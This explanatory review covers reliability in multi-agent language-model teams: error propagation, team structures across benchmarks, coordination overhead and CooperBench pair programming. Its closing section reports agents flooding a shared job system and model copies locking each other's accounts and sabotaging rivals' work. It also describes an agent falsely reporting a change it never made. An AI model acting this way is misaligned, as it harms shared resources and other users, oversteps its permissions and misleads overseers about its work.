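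Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six team structures, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. REPA's predicted order of the conditions, from least to most affected, had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 means the same order. A method that related the planted error directly to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47.

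REPA predicted the size of the changes less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.23 on average, slightly less than the direct method's 0.25. It also predicts how much the output changes, not how likely the output is to be wrong. It is therefore better suited to comparing designs and finding weak points than to forecasting a failure rate.

In these experiments, the damage also depended on how many agents saw the original error. When Yu and colleagues planted an error in material that all agents received, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Most teams could recover from one agent's bad input but not from a bad source they all shared, and the shared web sources in Kota's study caused the same kind of failure.

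### Copies of the last agent

Adding copies of one agent is a common way to make a chain more reliable. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) that copies of the last agent cannot remove an error they all receive from an earlier one. If the earlier agents deliver correct material 95% of the time and the last agent then succeeds 90% of the time, the chain is right 85.5% of the time. A majority vote among three independent copies of the last agent raises this to 0.95 × 0.972 = 92.3%, but no number of copies can raise it above 95% unless they can notice the bad material (own arithmetic).

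Tunctürk and colleagues argue this point but didn't test it. Their system looks up the official hazard warnings for chemicals. One agent finds the web page for a substance, another captures it as images, and a third reads the warnings from the images. They tested only the third step, using saved pages, so every copy of the third agent received correct input.

Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote failed in 1 of 90. As in the Colombian legal test, voting protected against the weaker models' errors but did not beat the best model.

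The one failure came from how the system combined answers. A call to Gemini had failed for technical reasons, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had missed a warning. As with von Neumann's majority organ, adding agents doesn't reduce the risk that the vote itself goes wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting procedure failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

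The study is too small to show how the vote generally compares with the best model. All seven of Gemini's failures were on the same substance, so ten runs on one substance provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped.

### True facts that do not get through

A chain can also fail because correct information never arrives. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had specialists classify the errors in messages between agents, using 824 records of agent teams at work. Corrupted content, such as a wrong fact or unit, made up 36.8% of the errors, and missing information made up 29.1%. In another 27.3%, a name or variable no longer meant the same thing to both agents. The remaining 6.8% were tasks given to an unsuitable agent. Lin and colleagues also built AgentAsk, which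 asks a short clarifying question when a handover looks incomplete or unclear. It raised accuracy by at most 4.69%.

Anthropic tested whether agents share information that only they have, using a task psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying a property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew supported the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better.

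In 400 episodes per model, groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could judge the evidence once it was in one place. If each of the four members had tossed a coin, the better option would have won a majority 31% of the time (own arithmetic). The weakest groups did worse than that because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which members often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree.

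Another of Anthropic's experiments tested the opposite problem, trusting an unreliable source. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, so it could find out only by noticing contradictions where the scouts' reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

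Anthropic argues that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. In the two-state model of a chain, a more sceptical agent likewise repairs more inherited errors but rejects more correct work. If scepticism doubles c from 0.2 to 0.4 and e from 0.05 to 0.1, reliability still levels off at 80% (own arithmetic). That level rises only if agents get better at telling true claims from false ones, so that c rises relative to e. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which suggests that a model can improve on one problem without getting worse on the other.

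## Five ways of organising agents compared on six benchmarks

False claims spread differently in chains, under a central agent and in groups where all agents communicate with each other, so a team's structure should also affect how often it succeeds. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same tasks, instructions and tools. The teams' success rate ranged from 81% higher to 70% lower than the single agent's, depending on the task and the structure. The average difference was close to zero.

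The four kinds of team differ in who can send messages to whom:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator gives work to three agents and combines their results, in up to five rounds. The three agents don't communicate with each other.
- Decentralized: three agents debate their answers for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
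- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a limited number of messages.

The main experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The average success rates were:

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Weakest team | Strongest team |
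|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Independent, about 55% | Centralized, 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | Independent, about 21% | Decentralized, 34.7% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Independent, about 56% | Decentralized, 66.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Centralized, 27.8% | Independent, 35.0% |
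| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | Independent, 44.4% | Hybrid, 51.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Independent, 17.0% | Hybrid, 34.6% |

### Why finance improved and Minecraft got worse

In Kim and colleagues' finance example, the single agent searched for news about a merger and found only superficial results. It then looked at company filings and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the centralized team, one agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third studied the effects on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

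These parts can run in parallel because none depends on what the others find. harryfloyd's blog post *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* suggests checking whether finishing one part requires knowing what was decided in another. If it does, the work is hard to divide.

The orchestrator accounts for only part of the improvement. Independent agents, which exchange no messages, raised the success rate from 34.9% to about 55%, which is roughly 70% of the gain that centralized teams achieved (own arithmetic). The exact size of the centralized teams' gain is unclear because their reported results for the three model families average 72%, not 63.1%.

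In PlanCraft, the agent has to make an object from the materials it holds. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team divided the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. Another checked the materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and messages between the agents used part of the budget.

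Unnecessary division can explain why centralized teams fell to 28.2% on PlanCraft. It explains the independent teams' 17.0% less convincingly, because they had no orchestrator to divide the work. They may simply have run out of turns. Three independent agents took an average of 11.4 turns between them, or 3.8 each (own arithmetic), while a single agent took 7.2. These averages cover several benchmarks, so they don't prove what happened in PlanCraft. But three independent agents with four turns each can't complete a recipe that requires six actions in a fixed order.

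The independent teams also had no way of choosing a successful attempt. If three agents had each succeeded 56.8% of the time, independently of each other, a perfect verifier would have raised the success rate to 92%, and a majority vote would have raised it to 60% (own arithmetic). Kim and colleagues deliberately left out voting to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Their results for independent teams therefore don't apply to systems like MAKER, which vote on every step.

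The best coding agents also lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job, according to the computer scientist Diyi Yang in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A centralized team took 27.7 turns and a single agent took 7.2, so the overhead was 285%. We calculated the last column of the table from their reported success rates and successes per token.

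| Structure | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Tokens compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 times |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 times |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 times |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 times |

The study's central claim is that all structures had the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. The last column contradicts this, unless the two figures count different kinds of tokens. The limits on turns differed. A single agent could take at most 10 turns, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 45 in total, with three turns per worker in each of five rounds.

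Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also consider the matching loose. They point out that Kim and colleagues report a matched average but describe no token limit enforced during each run.

If the teams did more work in total, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because they did worse despite the extra work, but their gains on finance are less so, because a single agent with three times as many turns might also have found more.

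### Where the extra work comes from

A group of n agents that all communicate with each other has n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 3 for 3 agents, 45 for 10 and 8,128 for 128. An orchestrator reduces this to one channel per worker, but it has to read and answer every message itself.

Fred Brooks made the argument about channels for human programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AI agents. Adding agents made each one more efficient at first, but in larger groups coordination overhead grew and each added agent helped less.

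Kim and colleagues estimate from their averages for teams of up to four agents that the number of turns grows in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. At that rate, ten agents would need about 157 turns. They conclude that agents on a fixed budget have too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. Their tests with up to nine agents don't show such a firm limit, since teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

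A fixed token budget also has to cover every agent's reasoning. If three agents share 4,800 tokens equally, each has 1,600 for its reasoning and messages. Messages are usually summaries, so they can leave out something another agent needs. In Anthropic's hidden-profile groups, for example, most models often failed to use facts that only one member knew.

Working in parallel saves time only on the parts of a job that can run side by side. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up. If a share f of the work can be divided among n agents and the rest has to happen in order, the job runs faster by a factor of

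1/((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 0.8 and 16 agents, the speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.05) = 4. No number of agents could raise it above 5, because the undivided fifth of the work takes as long as before.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that coordination takes. If coordinating each agent adds 1% of the original working time, the speed-up peaks at about 2.6 with nine agents and falls to 2.4 with sixteen (own arithmetic), because each agent after the ninth takes more time to coordinate than it saves.

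*Agensh* (2026) describes an experiment with much larger teams, each given six hours. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and worked on five demanding tasks scored by automatic tests. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. Using 128 agents instead of one therefore raised the score by only about half. The experiment held time equal but not computation, so it doesn't show that a team makes better use of the same resources than a single agent.

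### What the 17-fold error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Articles for software developers often quote these figures as if a badly organised team made 17 times as many mistakes. The study's introduction encourages this reading by describing individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

The figures come from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces, the records of what agents did during a run. Kim and colleagues define the figures as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They measure failed tasks separately, by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and report a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

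The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, since even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9 (own arithmetic). The product rule gives another bound. If a single agent fails with probability q, and a team of n equally reliable agents fails whenever any member does, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is never more than nq. Three workers can therefore at most triple the failure rate if each is as reliable as the single agent. That may not be true if the workers have smaller budgets.

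Based on average success rates, the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's ranges from 0.98 for decentralized teams to 1.18 for independent ones, slightly lower than the stated range. The ratio varies more on individual benchmarks. On PlanCraft, the failure rate rose from 43.2% for one agent to 83.0% for independent teams, a ratio of 1.9. On the finance benchmark, it fell from 65.1% for one agent to 36.9% for centralized teams, a ratio of 0.57 (own arithmetic).

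Independent teams had the highest amplification, which is hard to explain because their members don't coordinate and took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Amplification also did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

Checks between agents helped less than the paper's figure for factual errors suggests. The paper reports that structures with such checks had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but centralized teams failed on 53.7% of tasks, almost the same as the single agent's 53.4%.

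### The 45% rule

The study's best-known practical finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, by which voting helps when each voter is right more than half the time, because most of these teams gained or lost by dividing the work and revising it rather than by voting.

The two-state model of a chain could explain such a threshold (own derivation). Suppose a team repairs a fraction c of a single agent's failures but spoils a fraction e of its successes. As in the chain, reliability then moves towards c/(c + e), so the team does better than the single agent only if the agent's success rate is below that level. The stronger the agent, the fewer failures there are to repair and the more successes there are to spoil. A threshold of 45% means e is about 1.2 times c. If e were three times c, the threshold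 would be 25%.

So there is no reason to expect the same threshold for every task, and the benchmark averages don't all follow the rule. Decentralized teams did better than the single agent on Workbench, even though it scored 62.9% there, and centralized teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it scored only 34.4%.

Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from a statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations. In this model, adding agents helps less as the single agent's success rate rises. The threshold is the success rate at which this loss cancels out the general benefit of adding agents. The estimate of the general benefit is so uncertain that it could be zero or negative, so the threshold is uncertain too.

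The evidence for the loss is also weaker than 260 results would suggest, because they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value (the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect) rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for their finding that using a team hurts performance more on tasks with many tools rose from 0.002 to 0.205.

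They nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor. But its effect is positive, which means that all structures tend to do better where a single agent does better. That is different from teams losing their advantage there.

The rule has better support from a check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of the four teams each time, which favours teams and so makes the rule easier to confirm below 45% and harder to confirm above it. If the average of the four teams is used, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases (own arithmetic). Each result is based on only 20 tasks, so a single success rate could be off by about 20 percentage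 points.

Yang and Shi describe another weakness of such checks. If a single agent scores low by bad luck, its baseline is too low, and the gain from using a team looks too large. Let λ be the share of the variation in baselines that reflects real differences, and β the true change in the gain as the single agent's ability rises. The measured slope then tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ).

If λ = 0.8, the slope is −0.2 even when β is zero, so teams seem to help weak agents more although they don't. Yang and Shi simulated the 16-case check with no real relationship and found that the rule was right about 60% of the time. It was right in 15 of the 16 cases in only about 1% of simulations, so this problem alone probably doesn't explain the result.

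The full statistical model predicts success rates only moderately well, explaining 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simpler version, based only on the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The full model adds measures such as overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification, but each has only one value per structure, which Kim and colleagues applied to every benchmark. Five structures provide too few values to separate the effects of these measures, so the model can't show which of them makes teams fail.

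Kim and colleagues report that their model for choosing a team structure picks the best one in 87% of held-out cases. For three newer language models on BrowseComp-Plus, it picked the hybrid team each time and was wrong each time. With GPT-5.2, for example, the hybrid team scored 39% and the single agent scored 45%. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

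They also tested whether mixing strong and weak models could get a team past the threshold and found no evidence that it could. On BrowseComp-Plus, mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed decentralized teams scored 2 points higher. In each of three pairs of models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, but only by 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, which could be chance.

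### One agent and many on equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why a single agent should do at least as well on the same budget. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent knows about the task, and M a message that summarises C. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

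I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out information about the answer but can't add any. Anything that a second agent could conclude from the message, the first could also conclude by writing the same message and reading it. With ideal reasoning, the single agent therefore can't have a higher error rate than the team.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything in C and that M contains nothing missing from C. Real models often overlook details in a long text, so a well-chosen summary can help, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. If several agents search different sources, their messages can include facts that a single agent never found, and the theorem doesn't apply. This may be one reason why teams did well on financial research.

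Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require linking several facts, such as identifying a person from a book and then finding that person's birthplace. The single agent answered in one pass. Each of five kinds of team, including a chain and a debate, had to split the same number of reasoning tokens among its agents. With 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, the debate 38.0% and the chain 37.6%. The teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for either arrangement to reason usefully.

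Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget but the smallest. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less clear. With a budget of 500 tokens, the chain and the debate both scored 66% on one set of questions, compared with 60% for the single agent. But the token limits didn't work reliably for Gemini models. Teams produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit because they called the model several times, so their advantage may have come from extra computation.

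Teams of agents still do better than single agents at searching for information when they use newer models. Kim and colleagues found that the best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on BrowseComp-Plus from 36% to 50%. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) presents ScaleMAS, in which agents read each other's messages while they work. With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate on the same benchmark rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. ScaleMAS also did better than the other methods it was compared with, including agents working in parallel without such messages, when all used the same amount of computing.

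In ScaleMAS, eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one, while the formula of Kim and colleagues predicts about 15 times (own arithmetic). Each agent needed fewer turns because it could use what the others had found. With Claude-5-Sonnet, an agent in a group of eight made 80 tool calls per question, compared with 134 when it worked alone. Overhead therefore does not grow at the same rate in all teams.

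However, these gains still require more total computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its research system, in which an orchestrator sends out several search agents, used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to harryfloyd, Anthropic also found that token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in results on a browsing benchmark. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from searching more, which can be worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough.

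Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, using τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. An agent has to help a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company while following the company's rules. In the team version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on the rules. Yang and Shi limited the team's output to four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation, so the team could produce more output than the single agent usually did.

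The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that met the study's technical requirements, and about equally well in the other. In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help. With a team, the success rate instead fell from 32.7% to 19.3% in one and from 34.0% to 12.0% in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

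A team may thus not be worthwhile even when a single agent performs poorly. The study doesn't show whether teams help less as agents improve, because the estimated slope was compatible with both a steep decline and a moderate rise in the benefit of using a team. The result also depended on which simulator played the customer. In the combination where the team and the single agent were about equal, switching to the benchmark's usual simulator put the team 10 points ahead.

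A fault in the team's design explains part of its poor performance. The orchestrator decided what to change in the database without seeing the list of available tools, which only the database agent could see. As a result, the database agent carried out 25% of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. Other orders named tools that didn't exist or used the wrong labels, and the database agent refused or redirected many of them. In a small test, showing the orchestrator the list raised the share to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change.

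## Groups of agents building one game together

Agents that search for software vulnerabilities can easily work side by side, because a bug that one agent misses doesn't undermine what the others find. Agents that write one program together depend on each other much more, since each part has to work with parts that other agents are changing at the same time. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser.

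Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents in a group shared a message forum and a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. The first only told the agents to form teams and work together. The second prescribed teams such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive, who assigned the others work. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

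### Pull requests and code sharing

Programmers who share a repository usually make their changes in a separate branch, then open a pull request to ask for those changes to be merged, or combined, into the main version. Git, the most common program for this, compares the two versions with their common starting point. It combines the changes automatically unless both versions change the same block of lines. In that case, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to decide what the block should contain.

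A merge without conflicts can still break the program. If one agent renames a function and another adds a line elsewhere that uses the old name, Git reports no conflict, but the program fails when it reaches that line.

Anthropic measured the fraction of each group's pull requests that were merged by the end, and how much the group's agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, code sharing is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average over its files, weighted by the proportion of each file it wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18 (own arithmetic). Scores range from 0 for an agent that works alone on all its files to nearly 1 for an agent that makes only small contributions to other agents' files.

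A group of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests, and a group of 80 using Opus 4.6 opened 980, about 11 and 12 per agent (own arithmetic). Both groups merged few of them. The agents changed the same files and often abandoned pull requests when their changes conflicted. Small groups using either model merged a much larger share.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests even in large groups, but mainly because their agents hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, had a high merge rate while its agents worked on shared files. Its agents shared more code than those of the other models, but still not much.

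A high merge rate doesn't mean the product is good. The newer models merged far more than the older ones, but their games had incomprehensible interfaces, were very hard to learn and didn't run at a speed suited to human players. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games and says they need a lot of human direction. The smallest groups had 10 agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group built a better game than one agent would have.

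### Why conflicts grow faster than the team

In a shared project, an agent can do its own part correctly and still fail because the part conflicts with someone else's. The number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs of agents, which, like the number of communication channels, is n(n − 1)/2 for n agents. Suppose that all agents edit the same files, and that any two of them have a 1% chance of making conflicting changes before either merges (own arithmetic):

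| Agents | Pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance that one agent's change conflicts with no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 91% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 40 | 780 | 7.8 | 68% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 31.6 | 45% |

Groups with eight times as many agents have 70 times as many conflicts. An agent in the largest group has to resolve a conflict more than half the time, and meanwhile other agents may merge changes that conflict with its solution.

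Separate ownership reduces or removes these conflicts. If the 80 agents form eight groups of ten and each group keeps to its own files, only 360 pairs can conflict, and if every agent has its own files, none can. But many improvements to a game affect several files. Adding poison, for example, might require changes to the combat, inventory, health and display code, so if a different agent owns each of those files, none of them can add poison alone.

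Suppose each of the four changes has a 95% chance of being right. A single agent that can edit all four files succeeds 81% of the time (0.95^4). Four owners also need their changes to fit together, and if each of the six pairs fits 95% of the time, they succeed only 60% of the time (0.95^10, own arithmetic). They could avoid this risk by adding only features that fit inside one file, but this would limit them to a game made of loosely connected parts. Ownership is probably not the main reason the games were poor, since Sonnet 5's agents shared more code and their games were poor too.

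### Two agents, one feature each

The game had no automatic tests that could show whether it was correct. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents much smaller jobs that tests could grade. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features to the same library, and each feature changes about 52 lines of code on average. The researchers proved that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set, but the features usually require changes to the same parts of the code.

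Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code. The two could send each other messages at any time but couldn't see each other's changes. When they had finished, Khatua and colleagues merged the two results and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if all the tests passed. For comparison, a single agent had to implement both features. The success rates, worked out from the paper's counts, were:

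| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

By our calculation, the pairs solved 46% fewer tasks overall than the single agents. The paper's abstract reports an average loss of 30%, and an appendix that weights all difficulty levels equally reports 41%.

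By the product rule alone, splitting two features between two equally good agents shouldn't lower the success rate, because both features have to be right either way. For GPT-5, however, splitting the work had the same effect as adding a step that succeeds only 58% of the time (own arithmetic). In the conference version of the study, Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks in which each agent could implement its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half the time when they worked as a pair.

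The conference version also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three out of ten. People can therefore divide this work successfully. They may also have been better programmers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, but the tasks in which each agent could do its own part are strong evidence that coordination was a problem.

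In a smaller test with 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. If the only risk were that an agent got its own part wrong, four agents should have succeeded 0.686^2 = 47% of the time. Suppose instead that each agent does its part correctly with probability s and each pair of parts fits together with probability r. Then n agents succeed with probability

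s^n × r^(n(n−1)/2).

The results for two and three agents give s = 0.885 and r = 0.875. With these values, the formula predicts 28% for four agents, close to the measured 30% (own arithmetic). The formula fits the results better than individual errors alone, but one successful prediction from so few tasks doesn't establish it.

### What messages did and didn't fix

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. To test whether the messages helped, Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without them. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's pairs passed 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. The benchmark also has an automatic step for resolving conflicts, which first keeps both agents' lines and then uses a small language model. After this step, the pairs passed 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that could be resolved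 automatically anyway.

One task shows why. Two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first added an option to treat capital and small letters as different, which was supposed to be off by default. The second added an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The second agent reported that the first agent's option was on by default, and neither noticed the mistake. Khatua and colleagues use "spatial coordination" to mean agreement about where to edit, and "semantic coordination" to mean agreement about what the code should do.

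Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. The difference appeared at almost every level of difficulty, so it wasn't just because pairs planned more on easy tasks. These figures measure only conflicts, which the messages could reduce without raising the success rate.

To find the causes of failure, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three groups:

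- Expectation (42%): an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner worked as if it weren't. In one run, an agent warned its partner not to add a certain piece of code because it was adding it itself. The partner added it anyway, and the merged program kept the partner's faulty version.
- Commitment (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check at particular lines, but the check was missing after the merge.
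- Communication (26%): the agents didn't exchange the information they needed. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

These shares are rough, since they come from 50 runs and one run often has several problems. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence, the ability to understand others and coordinate with them. But the benchmark's rules made some of these failures harder to avoid, because an agent couldn't open its partner's code and had to rely on the partner's description of it.

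### Sharing code and appointing a lead

Two later reports from the benchmark's website test how much the rules affect results. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs that could only send messages passed 13 of 50 tasks. Pairs that could also exchange code through a shared Git repository passed 28, and a single agent passed 24. In this small sample, access to each other's code removed most or all of the pairs' disadvantage relative to a single agent.

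CooperBench's *2026 05 23 coordination full dataset* (2026) covers agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on almost the whole benchmark. Pairs with a shared repository passed 51% of tasks, while a single agent passed 56%. In 32% of the pairs, both agents ended up with identical code. They had each copied the other's work until only one of the two features was left.

A third arrangement did best, with 61%. One agent was the lead and the other a member, and they shared a task list and a page for notes. After the member finished its feature, the lead spent about two more minutes adding it to its own code and rerunning the tests. Conflicts were even more common than in the pairs without a lead, but one agent was responsible for resolving them. Anthropic's chief-executive instructions were meant to create a similar arrangement on a larger scale, although that chief assigned work to many agents and didn't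 have to combine all of it.

The team's lead over the single agent is uncertain. The report leaves out 16 tasks for the team but none for the single agent, and if the team had failed all 16, its success rate would be just under 60% (own arithmetic). The team also probably used more computation, since it had two agents. When the team failed, the merged code was usually so broken that none of the tests could run, and the agent that combined the results was itself a source of failure, like von Neumann's majority organ.

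### An earlier record of how teams fail

Before these experiments, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. They read 150 records closely to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. MAST describes models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show how often current models fail in each way.

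*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups of failures in MAST. System design issues include agents that violate their task or role and teams with no clear rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes agents drifting from the task and ignoring what another agent has said. Task verification failures occur when a team checks its results too little or incorrectly.

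Several of these failures still occurred in the 2026 experiments. CooperBench's agents ignored each other's plans and warnings, and most models in Anthropic's hidden-profile groups failed to use facts that only one member knew. Verification is still a weakness. One set of instructions for the game asked for play testers, but the groups still didn't produce a game that people could reasonably play.

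*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. No other kind of failure distinguished failed runs from successful ones so clearly. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a wrong final answer must have got past any check the agents made.

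Other failures on the list depend on how a team shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that agents don't lose the conversation history, restart the conversation or repeat steps when each one keeps its own record of the work. Changing a team's design can therefore remove some failures without changing the models.

### When agents compete for the same system

Agents can also fail together without sharing any code. In one case, agents flooded Anthropic's job system with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second.

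The behaviour makes sense for each agent individually. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. An agent that alone doubles its rate gets 2/11, or 18%. But if all ten double their rates, as copies of one model are likely to do, each is back at 10% and the system must handle twice as many requests (own arithmetic). The number of rejected requests overstates the harm, since an agent may have submitted the same job thousands of times. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

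Conflicting instructions led to worse behaviour. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. In 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

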